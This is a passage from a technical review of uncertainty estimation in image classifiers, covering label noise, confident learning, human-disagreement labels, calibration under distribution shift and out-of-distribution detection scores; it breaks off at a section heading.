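A transition matrix *T* summarises the first two models. The entry *T(i, j)* is the probability that an annotator records label *j* when the true class is *i*, so each row adds up to one. If *p(i | x)* are the true class probabilities for an image, the probability of recording label *j* is

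p̃(j | x) = Σ p(i | x) T(i, j),

where the sum runs over the true classes *i*. Input-dependent noise needs a different matrix for every image, which nobody can estimate without further assumptions.

Suppose there are ten classes, and annotators replace 20% of the labels with one of the other nine, chosen evenly. The diagonal entries of *T* are then 0.8 and all the others are 0.2/9, or about 0.022. A clear 7 has a true entropy of zero. A perfect learner of the recorded labels gives it 80% for the 7 and 2.2% for each other digit, so it reports

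−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂(0.2/9) ≈ 1.36 bits.

With the noisy labels, a perfect learner's uncertainty about the clear image is 1.36 bits, more than the 1 bit it would have with clean labels about an image that could equally be a 1 or a 7. The noisy labels raise its uncertainty about the ambiguous image to 2.03 bits. The gap between the two images shrinks from 1 bit to 0.67, so noise raises the uncertainty of both and makes real ambiguity harder to detect.

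The uncertainty also depends on the pattern of errors. If the same 20% of 7s all became 1s, the clear 7 would get only 0.72 bits. Published noise rates aren't always comparable. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) redraws labels from all the classes, including the original one, so with ten classes a nominal 20% changes only 18% of them. With a perfect learner, the clear 7 would then get 1.25 bits.

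Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, prove a two-class version of this result. With unlimited data, a linear classifier's confidence equals one minus the noise rate of its training labels. If the test labels are cleaner, the classifier is right more often than its probabilities suggest. They saw the same underconfidence in a network trained on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, after corrupting each label with 30% probability.

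The aleatoric estimate therefore describes the labelling process as well as the input, and better labelling can reduce it. Suppose three annotators, each with the 20% error rate, label every image independently. The majority label is used, or one of the three is picked at random if they all differ. The error rate then falls to 7.6%, and the entropy of a clear 7 falls from 1.36 to 0.63 bits. Collecting more labels from single annotators would leave the entropy at 1.36 bits. More generally, Gala argues that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only while the process that generates the data stays the same. A better sensor or more careful annotators would change that process.

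However, labels chosen by majority vote make an ambiguous image look clearer than it is. If 70% of careful readers call an image a 1 and 30% call it a 7, a vote among three of them returns a 1 about 78% of the time.

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that the usual priors for Bayesian neural networks assume far too much label noise on well-curated datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR, where labelling an image again would add little information. They use this to explain why these networks often predict better with a "cold" posterior, which concentrates on the parameters that fit the data best. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) tests a related idea and reports that adding noise to CIFAR-10 labels removed the advantage of cold posteriors and eventually reversed it. An aleatoric estimate can thus be wrong because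 the model's assumptions about the annotators are wrong.

Sources disagree about how much noise such benchmarks contain. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) says their aleatoric uncertainty is essentially zero, while the textbook-style *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) says it is never exactly zero because every dataset has some wrong labels. Both can be nearly right, since even MNIST contains a few clear labeling errors.

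### When the network memorises the errors

The 1.36-bit calculation assumes that the classifier learns how often labels are wrong. A large network can instead memorise each wrong label, and so reach almost perfect accuracy on its training set even when a large share of the labels are random.

A network usually learns the patterns shared by the correctly labelled images first and memorises the exceptions later. *United We Stand* (2023) notes that test accuracy falls towards the end of training as the network memorises false labels. Stopping early can therefore preserve something like the ideal 80% confidence. Zhao and colleagues attribute the underconfidence of their network trained on noisy labels to early stopping. Its validation accuracy peaked at epoch 61 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), compared with epoch 172 for the network trained on clean labels. If training continues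 until the network fits every label, it can still reduce its loss by scaling up its logits, which pushes its confidence towards 100% on test images as well.

Suppose ten such networks classify a new, clear 7. Eight predict 7, one predicts 1 and one predicts 9, all with full confidence. The expected entropy is zero and the mutual information is 0.92 bits. The uncertainty came entirely from bad labels, but under these formulas it is all epistemic. For a mislabelled training image that all ten networks have memorised, both estimates are close to zero, so a search for high uncertainty would miss the error.

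*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measures memorisation by how much a network's predictions depend on the recorded labels once the true class is known. In the ten-class example, this dependence can range from zero to 1.36 bits. A network that has learned only the error rate makes the same prediction for every clear 7, whatever its recorded label, so its dependence is zero and its predictions have 1.36 bits of entropy. A network that has memorised every label has a dependence of 1.36 bits, and its predictions have zero entropy.

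Between these extremes, networks disagree about the wrong labels. In *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks*, Shwartz, Stern and Weinshall (2022) trained ensembles on noisy data and counted, after each epoch, how many members predicted each image's recorded label. The members learned correctly labelled images at roughly the same time but learned the wrong labels at different times. In an ensemble of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% uniform noise, agreement rose while the members learned the clean images, then fell as they memorised the wrong labels. The epistemic estimate for mislabelled images should therefore depend on when training stops.

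Their method for finding errors uses this timing. It scores each image by the share of ensemble members that predicted its recorded label, averaged over training. It then fits two overlapping distributions to the scores and treats the labels in the lower group as suspect. The method doesn't require a clean validation set or a known noise rate. *Uncertainty Based Detection and Relabeling of Noisy Image Labels* (2019) also reported good detection by combining an ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout.

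Memorisation is probably not the only way label noise affects the epistemic estimate. Shuffling labels generally raises the aleatoric estimate, as de Jong and colleagues and Wimmer and colleagues found, but its effect on the epistemic estimate depends on the training. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) corrupted between 10% and 50% of the training labels and measured both estimates on clean test images. When they trained a whole Bayesian network on CIFAR-10, each 1% increase in the aleatoric estimate came with a change of at most 0.04% in mutual information, the epistemic estimate. When they froze a pretrained network and trained only a Bayesian head, the change was between 0.74% and 1.83%. They suspect the frozen features caused the larger change, because those features weren't trained to produce sensible variation between predictions.

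Gala reports that starting from a pretrained model makes a classifier's accuracy much more robust to label noise, and raises the question of whether a simple linear classifier on frozen features might be enough. Practitioners who make this choice to protect accuracy may also mix up their estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

### Finding the wrong labels with confident learning

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) sorts the remedies into methods that estimate the structure of the noise and methods that try to be robust without doing so. A prominent example of the former is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, assembled from older ideas and released as the software package cleanlab. It assumes class-dependent noise and works with any classifier that outputs probabilities:

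1. Split the data into parts, usually four, and predict each part with a model trained on the others. No model then judges a label that it could have memorised.
2. For each class, average the probability that the models give to that class over all images carrying its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each image, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable one as the likely true class. If there are none, leave the image out of the count.
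4. Enter the image in a matrix with one row per recorded label and one column per likely true class. Entries off the diagonal count suspected errors.
5. Rescale each row to match the number of images with that label, then divide by the total. The result estimates how often each pair of recorded and true labels occurs.
6. Remove the suspects and train a new model on the rest, giving extra weight to classes that lost many images.

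Suppose the probability threshold is 0.9 for the 1s and 0.7 for the 7s. If the model gives an image labelled 1 a probability of 0.75 of being a 7 and 0.2 of being a 1, the image counts as a 7 mislabelled as a 1. If the probabilities are 0.6 for a 7 and 0.4 for a 1, neither class reaches its threshold and the method ignores the image. Separate thresholds help because networks are often more confident about some classes than others. Taking the most probable class would count too many images as mislabelled examples of the classes about which the model is more confident.

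Northcutt and colleagues prove that the matrix identifies the errors exactly under certain conditions. The main ones are that each label is more likely for its own class than for any other, and that errors in the predicted probabilities are too small to carry them across a threshold. Real networks won't always meet the latter condition, so the experiments matter more. These are test accuracies on CIFAR-10 after adding class-dependent noise:

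| Wrong training labels | Ordinary training | INCV, a rival that selects clean data by repeated cross-validation | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78.4% | 87.8% | 91.1% |
| 40% | 60.2% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| 70% | 27.0% | 28.3% | 32.4% |

The method found 86% of the wrong labels at the 20% noise level, but only 67% of the images it flagged were mislabeled. It still improved accuracy, presumably because losing some correctly labeled images does less harm than keeping mislabeled ones. At 70% noise, none of the methods produced a useful classifier.

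Because ImageNet had no true labels for comparison, Northcutt and colleagues had people check 500 of the flagged images. They confirmed a problem in 58%, including images with several objects and images with overlapping classes. The most common estimated confusion was between "projectile" and "missile": 645 images labelled "projectile" probably belonged under "missile", and another 433 had the reverse problem. This suggests badly defined classes more than careless annotators. The method also flagged sarcastic Amazon reviews as errors because its simple text model did not detect the sarcasm.

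The same paper's introduction calls the label noise aleatoric and the model's errors epistemic, but a later passage on the proof swaps the terms. Label noise can be considered aleatoric because annotation errors are a source of randomness for anyone learning from the labels, or epistemic because someone can check whether a particular label is wrong.

Later work has found errors in many other benchmarks, including their test sets. Gala cites a 2026 study that obtained new annotations for KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, and found that at least 24.6% of the original pedestrian annotations were missing or inaccurate. Wrong test labels also distort the evaluation of uncertainty estimates. For example, if an image of a 7 is mislabeled as a 1 in the test set, a model that confidently predicts 7 is scored as confidently wrong.

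None of this separates errors from legitimate disagreement, and removing suspected errors may also remove the ambiguous images from which a model could learn accurate aleatoric uncertainty. Gala points to two language-processing projects that directly address how to separate the two, *VariErr NLI* (2024) and *NUTMEG* (2025), and argues that computer vision has fallen behind on this.

### Training on human disagreement

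The alternative to cleaning labels is to record how people disagree about them. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 judgements from 2,571 online workers on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, or about 51 per image. The dataset, CIFAR-10H, gives the share of people who chose each class for each image. An image that 40 people call a cat and 10 call a dog becomes a training target of 80% cat and 20% dog.

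Because the human labels cover the test images, Peterson and colleagues trained eight network designs on the test set, holding out a different tenth each time, and tested them on the standard training set of 50,000 images. They also trained a control for each design on the same images with single labels.

On the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, human labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% and cut cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving the correct class a low probability, from 0.7 to 0.5. On ImageNet-Far, a shifted test set that stretches the original classes by, for example, counting zebras as horses, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4% and cross-entropy fell from 2.9 to 1.8. The networks still misclassified nearly half of the ImageNet-Far images, but with much less confidence.

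Peterson and colleagues also tested whether other ways of softening labels work as well as using the distribution of human labels for each image. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on several kinds of target, including blends of two images and their labels, and one average human distribution per class. Networks trained on the distributions for individual images predicted held-out human judgements best. Drawing a single label from that distribution each time the network saw the image worked about equally well. Most of these draws match the majority label. The others would normally count as errors, but they do no harm, probably because their frequency matches the ambiguity of the image and a label that keeps changing is impossible to memorise.

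The title's claim of robustness is only partly true for adversarial examples. Against the fast gradient sign method, which alters every pixel in a single step to increase the loss, human labels roughly halved the cross-entropy and improved accuracy in five of the eight designs. Accuracy fell slightly in two designs and was unchanged in one. Under projected gradient descent, which repeats such steps, the loss rose more slowly with human labels, but accuracy still fell to 1%, compared with 0% without them.

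Collecting fifty judgements per image is expensive. Peterson and colleagues found most of the human uncertainty in about 30% of the images, so a project could collect extra labels only for those. Asking each annotator for a confidence rating seems cheaper, but stated confidence was not necessarily well calibrated in a 2026 study that Gala describes, in which more than 100 people marked objects in murky underwater images.

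### Learning input-dependent noise

Most datasets have one label per image, so a model has to infer from similar images where the labels are unreliable. A heteroscedastic classifier does this by predicting how noisy the label is for each input ("heteroscedastic" means that the variance differs between inputs). It uses Kendall and Gal's two output heads, one for the mean of each logit and one for its variance. During training, the program averages the probabilities over random draws of the logits and compares the result with the recorded label.

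If the logits of two classes differ by 4 with no variance, the model gives the favoured class a probability of 98%, and a label for the other class produces a loss of 5.8 bits. If the difference still averages 4 but has a standard deviation of 5, the average probability falls to about 78%, and the loss on the contradictory label falls to a little over 2 bits. The loss on a label that agrees rises from 0.03 to about 0.4 bits. A high variance therefore reduces the average loss only where the labels conflict often enough, and training raises the variance there.

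*A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) applies this design to mislabelled data and argues that noise modelling will matter more as datasets grow and epistemic uncertainty shrinks. Early versions gave each logit an independent variance. Later versions also estimate how the logits vary together, revealing which pairs of classes annotators confuse. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Noisy Labels in Earth Observation* (2025) applies the technique to Earth observation, where label noise is also a problem.

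The method's weakness is that its loss depends only on the averaged probabilities. A model can reach an average probability of 78% with a high variance or with a smaller difference between the mean logits, and both fit the labels equally well. The variance also doesn't distinguish careless annotation from an ambiguous image.

Most datasets lack the reference needed to check predicted noise. Accuracy is a poor substitute, because a model that classifies an ambiguous image correctly should still assign it high aleatoric uncertainty. The best available test compares the estimate for each image with the spread of many human labels, as in CIFAR-10H. Mucsányi and colleagues concluded from their 2024 benchmark that no method yet gave highly accurate aleatoric estimates, and Gala still cited that conclusion in 2026.

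## Distribution shift

Distribution shift, unlike label noise, is supposed to raise mainly the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This rise is mathematically guaranteed in one simple statistical model, but not in most neural networks.

### A slope learned from ten points

Suppose an outcome follows a line through the origin plus noise, *y = wx + noise*, where the noise has a variance of 1. The learner's prior for the slope *w* is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The learner then sees ten training points, each at *x* = 1 or *x* = −1. Because the noise variance is 1, Bayes' theorem implies that one over the slope's posterior variance equals one over its prior variance plus the sum of the squared inputs. This is 1 + 10 = 11, so the posterior variance is 1/11.

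The prediction at *x* is the slope times *x*, so its epistemic variance is *x*²/11. The noise variance is 1 at every *x*. Epistemic variance therefore makes up 8% of the total at *x* = 1 (0.09 of 1.09) and 90% at *x* = 10 (9.1 of 10.1).

In the same example, a single new point at *x* = 10 would reduce the epistemic variance there from 9.1 to 0.90, slightly more than ninety new points at *x* = 1 or −1, which would reduce it to 0.99. Those ninety points help only because the model assumes a straight line. Without such an assumption, more data from the same source may not help.

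That assumption also makes the epistemic variance zero at *x* = 0, although no training point lies there, because every line the model considers passes through the origin. The variance doesn't depend on the observed outcomes. If they were large and positive at both *x* = 1 and *x* = −1, no line through the origin would fit them, yet the epistemic variance would be the same. It measures uncertainty about the slope but not about whether the relationship is a line.

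### Why ordinary networks grow more confident

Most image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such networks do the opposite of the straight-line model. The proof has three steps:

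1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. Multiply an input by a growing number α, so that it moves outwards along a ray. The regions are convex, so the ray can't leave one and return to it. After finitely many crossings it stays in one region for good.
3. In that last region each logit changes at a fixed rate as α grows. The class with the highest rate pulls ahead without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

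The only exceptions are rays on which classes tie for the highest rate, which normal training is very unlikely to produce. With two classes, a lead of 1 between the logits gives a confidence (the probability of the most probable class) of 73%, a lead of 5 gives 99.3% and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. Temperature scaling, a common fix that divides all the logits by one constant, only delays this rise in confidence. With a constant of 2, the confidence reaches the same levels twice as far out.

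Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues tested whether a similar effect still occurs, using images of random noise. They multiplied the pixel values until a network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. They then forced the values back into the valid range, and the network's confidence was still above 95% on 99.9% of the images.

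The problem is milder for ordinary unfamiliar images. A network trained on MNIST had a mean confidence of 99% on digits and 82% on handwritten letters. That 82% is still too high for a classifier that has never seen a letter. Training the same network to assign equal probability to every class on noise images, and on the worst cases near them, reduced its confidence on noise from 46% to the minimum of 10%. Its confidence on letters fell only to 75%, so noise is a poor substitute for unfamiliar images that resemble the training data.

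Radial basis function networks avoid the growth because each unit responds only near its own centre, so all the logits become nearly equal far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitably designed extra class can also prevent the problem in ReLU networks, because that class dominates the original ones far from the data.

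For an ensemble of ordinary ReLU networks, the theorem implies that each member's entropy goes to zero along almost every ray, so the expected entropy, which measures aleatoric uncertainty, does too. The mutual information can still be high, but only if the members predict different classes.

### A Bayesian last layer

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replaced the fixed weights of a trained network with a Gaussian distribution over them and showed that treating the last layer this way is enough to limit the confidence. Let φ be the features that enter the last layer, μ the mean of the last layer's weights and Σ their covariance. For two classes, the confidence is then approximately the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−|z|), of

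z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ).

The numerator of *z* is the ordinary logit. The term φᵀΣφ is the logit's variance and grows with the square of the features, just as *x*²/11 does in the regression example. Far from the data, the numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to distance, so *z* levels off.

With a single feature whose weight has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the confidence is 70% at φ = 1 and never exceeds 83%. Fixing the weight at 1 would give 99.995% at φ = 10. If the mean is three times the standard deviation, the limit rises to 99.2%. The theorem guarantees that the limit is below 100%, but it may still be far too high.

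Kristiadi and colleagues proved this for two classes and tested it with more, using noise images scaled up 2,000 times. On the CIFAR-10 network, a last-layer Laplace approximation reduced the mean confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%. On the MNIST network, confidence stayed at 99.9% with the last-layer approximation and fell to 56% only with one of the approximations that covered all the layers. The CIFAR-10 result is also partly due to tuning, because the researchers chose the width of the prior partly by how uncertain it made the network on noise. On photographs of house numbers, a more natural test, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence fell from 62.5% to 45.9%. The drawback was that its confidence on CIFAR-10 itself also fell, from 97.1% to 92.8%.

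### The objection: it depends on the prior

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, reject the idea that Bayesian inference makes a model uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. In their simplest argument, a learner has only two hypotheses, which give different predictions for every input. A little data from a small region is enough to rule one out, which leaves the learner with no epistemic uncertainty anywhere, including in regions it has never observed.

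A real network can represent vastly more functions than two, but D'Angelo and Henning argue that this isn't enough, because uncertainty depends on the prior over functions, meaning how plausible each function is taken to be before seeing data. They study this prior with Gaussian processes, which describe it by how strongly the outputs at any two inputs are correlated. Under the common RBF kernel, the correlation depends only on the distance between the inputs. With a prior variance of 1 and one noise-free training point, the epistemic variance at distance *d* from that point is 1 − exp(−*d*²/*l*²), where *l* is a length the modeller chooses. The variance is 0.01 at *d* = 0.1*l*, 0.63 at *d* = *l* and 0.98 at *d* = 2*l*. Uncertainty therefore starts high everywhere and falls only near data, as the framework requires.

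Infinitely wide ReLU networks also correspond to Gaussian processes, so their posterior can be computed exactly. Their kernel isn't a function of distance, and their uncertainty did not follow the training data in the same way. In a test on pairs of MNIST digits, some images of clothing got much lower uncertainty than some test digits. The test compared extreme cases, so it is little evidence about average uncertainty, but it shows that unfamiliar inputs are not guaranteed to get higher uncertainty than familiar ones. Poor approximation cannot explain this result because the inference was exact.

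The objection is stronger for data with a known structure. D'Angelo and Henning fitted a periodic curve with an RBF prior and with a prior that allows only periodic functions. The periodic prior halved the test error, from 0.029 to 0.014, and its uncertainty stayed low far outside the training range. That confidence is justified if the pattern repeats there. An input can be far from the training data and still be easy to predict, so a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty may not reliably detect unfamiliar inputs.

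Faithful Bayesian inference can also harm the predictions themselves. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that stays close to the true posterior. Their Bayesian network was over 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinarily trained network on clean CIFAR-10 images, but on heavily pixelated images it reached only 44% accuracy, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

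Izmailov and colleagues explain the reversal with the corner pixels of MNIST, which are black (zero) in every image. The weights attached to these pixels never affect a training prediction, so their posterior is the same as their prior. Ordinary training pushes such weights towards zero, but the Bayesian network draws them at random, and they spoil the prediction when noise brightens the corners of a test image. The uncertainty about these weights is justified, because the data contain no information about them. But a person would assume that the corners don't matter, and the usual prior doesn't include that assumption. Izmailov and colleagues improved the results by using a prior that includes it.

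### An unfamiliar object or a hidden one

Besides making inputs unfamiliar, a shift can remove information that the labels depend on. For example, a new scanner might erase the top stroke of one in five 7s in a set of perfectly legible handwritten digits, half of them 1s and half 7s. One in six of the scans that look like a 1 would then be a 7. Even a perfect classifier would have 0.65 bits of aleatoric uncertainty about each of these scans, up from zero with the old scanner.

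A classifier trained on the old scans would miss this. A 7 without its top stroke looks like an ordinary 1, so every member of an ensemble would confidently predict a 1, and the estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would both be close to zero. Labelled scans from the new machine would teach the classifier the true rate of one in six. After that, more labels wouldn't help, but rescanning the page might.

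Besides removing information, most corruptions make an image look unusual, which adds epistemic uncertainty. Other changes remove no information. If a scanner swaps black and white, for example, every digit is as readable as before, so all the added uncertainty should be epistemic.

The best response depends on whether an object is clearly visible but unfamiliar or blocked from view, a contrast drawn by de Jong and colleagues. A person may recognise the unfamiliar object, but asking a person about the hidden one is useless if they see the same picture, so the remedy is to take another. In de Jong and colleagues' summary of how the estimates actually behave, the unfamiliar object raises the epistemic estimate and lowers the aleatoric one, while the hidden object raises both. An operator therefore can't tell from a high epistemic estimate alone whether to ask an expert or take another picture.

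### Calibration as corruption grows

Most large studies of shift test whether a model's overall confidence is still calibrated, which is simpler than testing how it splits uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. A classifier is calibrated if its predictions with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. If the classifier is right 70% of the time in a group with an average confidence of 80%, that group's gap is 0.1.

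The best-known early benchmark is Ovadia, Nado and colleagues' *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images and tested them on 80 corrupted versions of each test set, made by applying 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the corruption grew. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the calibration error across the corrupted test sets.

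| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Dropout in the last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

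Temperature scaling worked well on mild corruption but much less well on severe corruption, because the researchers had fitted its constant to clean images. The ensemble had the lowest error on severe corruption, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network didn't help, so the advantage probably comes from averaging different networks rather than from their combined size. Last-layer dropout made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. Kristiadi and colleagues studied a different method, Laplace, but the dropout result suggests that adding uncertainty to the last layer isn't always enough.

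Even the best methods were overconfident when inputs came from new classes. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from 10 classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unknown classes. The ensemble again did best, but fewer than 65% of its predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct.

### Current vision models

The pattern of growing overconfidence reported in 2019 no longer holds for every network. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image classifiers with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, which had been pretrained extensively on a larger image collection. The newer networks were underconfident on clean ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% versus 81.8%) but had a higher calibration error (0.094 versus 0.038).

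As corruption increased, the newer networks became less accurate but better calibrated. Shift raised their confidence relative to their accuracy, as it does for older networks, and this offset some of their initial underconfidence. The same happened on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected using the original ImageNet procedure. Calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

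This underconfidence is a useful margin of safety, but it isn't evidence that the networks detect corrupted images as unfamiliar. Correcting the underconfidence removes that margin. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised EVA's by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two strongest levels of corruption.

The margin also disappeared when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on photographs of skin lesions. Calibration error again rose with corruption, including for ConvNeXt and BEiT. They attribute the earlier robustness to pretraining on vast numbers of similar images, but that can't be the whole explanation, because their Vision Transformer had also been pretrained on a large version of ImageNet and still became overconfident. They also list regularisation during training as a possible cause, which fits the evidence at least as well.

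Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, support this reading with more realistic shifts. They trained 420 models on eight tasks in which the test images came from, for example, a different mammography scanner, a different tissue stain or wildlife cameras in new places. Among networks trained from scratch and not adjusted afterwards, combining label smoothing, which moves a little of each training target's probability onto the other classes, with a penalty on very confident predictions gave the lowest calibration error under shift on seven of the eight tasks. Methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on images like those used in training.

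Adding photographs of textures to the images used for temperature scaling could also improve a single network, even when the task was reading X-rays. Temperature scaling has only one constant, so it can't lower confidence only on shifted images. The gain must come from a change applied to every input, which explains the worse results on familiar ones. Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to rise only on unfamiliar inputs.

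More encouragingly, the study found that networks fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad collections of images) were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch. A comparison of model sizes suggested that the pretraining was responsible. Ensembles of just three networks improved calibration further, as ensembles had in 2019. They performed best under shift when the researchers applied temperature scaling to each member before averaging and did not use the texture images.

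Ensemble members can still all make the same mistake, such as reading a capital O as a zero. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find prostate tumours in infrared images, which record the chemistry of the tissue. Retraining on images with all spatial detail removed lowered test accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the original networks had gained almost nothing from the shapes in the tissue. If every member of an ensemble has learned to ignore shape, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty should barely change when tissue has ordinary chemistry but a completely unfamiliar structure.

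## Flagging outliers and out-of-distribution inputs

An outlier detector computes a score for each input and triggers an action when the score passes a threshold. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty can serve as the score if it ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones.

### From score to action

Developers usually have to choose the threshold without any outliers, because they don't know what inputs the system will receive in use. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified Uncertainty Calibration*, describe a common method. The developer computes the score on held-out images from the training distribution and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile. The detector then rejects every input that scores above the threshold, including the most unusual 5% of familiar images. This fixes the false alarm rate at 5%, but the developer still doesn't know what share of outliers the detector will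 catch.

The right action depends on the system. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews detectors for machines such as self-driving cars. Engineers define an "operational design domain" for such a machine, which is the set of conditions under which they claim it is safe. For a traffic-sign reader built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside this domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training set may contain too few examples. The model may also have failed to learn some other sign because the developers chose training settings for the best overall score.

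A car might respond to all these signs the same way, such as by slowing down or handing control to a person. The later repairs would differ, because more data would help with the rare sign, but the sign the model failed to learn might need a change to the training. Hodge and colleagues want developers to plan both the immediate action and the repair before deploying the system.

### Five scores

In the table, *p(y)* is the predicted probability of class *y*, *f(y)* is its logit, and H is entropy. For an ensemble of M networks, *p̄* is the average prediction. φ is the features of the input, μ(c) is the mean features of class *c*, and S is the covariance of the training features around their class means.

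| Score | Formula | Kind of uncertainty it is meant to track |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | largest *p(y)*; a low value counts as unusual | Mainly aleatoric |
| Mutual information | H(*p̄*) minus the average H of the M predictions | Epistemic |
| Energy | −T log Σ exp(*f(y)*/T), summed over classes, usually with T = 1 | Epistemic, as a substitute for density |
| Mahalanobis distance (squared) | smallest (φ − μ(c))ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ − μ(c)) over the classes | Epistemic |
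| Input density | −log *p(x)* | Epistemic, or a separate "domain" uncertainty |

Computing the maximum softmax probability requires only one ordinary network. The score doesn't distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, and it fails to flag any unfamiliar input that the network classifies with confidence.

The energy score uses information that the softmax discards. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the logits (10, 5) and (5, 0) both give the first class a probability of 99.3%. Their energies are −10.01 and −5.01. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), which proposed the score, reports a network whose confidence was 1.0 on a familiar image and 0.99 on an out-of-distribution photograph of a house number. The energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. Unusual inputs should therefore have higher energy, closer to zero. *Uncertainty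 in Machine Learning* states the reverse, which contradicts both this example and its own formula.

The score shares a weakness that Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz point out in the largest logit, a closely related measure. Logits can keep growing far from the training data, so a strange enough input may look more familiar than a training image.

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1 within each class. An input that differs from the nearest class mean by 10 units in the first feature alone has a squared distance of 1, which is unremarkable. A 10-unit difference in the second feature alone gives a squared distance of 100.

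Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz justify treating density as a measure of epistemic uncertainty by factorising the probability of an image and its label, *p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x)*. They link the first factor to aleatoric uncertainty and the second to epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty defined this way depends on how typical the input is, whereas mutual information measures disagreement about its label. A detector based on one definition can fail where one based on the other succeeds.

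### Training with example outliers

Developers who can collect some outliers may use them in training. The best-known method, outlier exposure, minimises

average loss on training images + α × average loss on outliers,

where the target for every outlier is equal probability for all classes and α is a weight that the developer chooses. With ten classes, a network that gives one class 99% for an outlier and splits the rest evenly has a loss of 8.8 bits on it. The minimum, 3.32 bits, requires 10% for every class.

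*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) contrasts this with training on the energy score, which penalises an outlier only if its energy falls below a chosen margin. This widens the energy gap between familiar images and outliers without specifying the class probabilities.

If outlier exposure trains every member of an ensemble to output equal probabilities for outliers, the detector may work well, but the entropy formulas count all of the uncertainty as aleatoric.

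The larger drawback is that the outliers encountered in use may not resemble the outlier examples used in training. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure. This improved its detection of most datasets with new classes, but not of MNIST digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. Its accuracy also fell by more than 10% on shifted images that still had valid labels, because the training had made it uncertain about a wide range of images.

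The same researchers tested an alternative, an extra class for "anything else". They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network learned to reject bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### Why most alarms can be false

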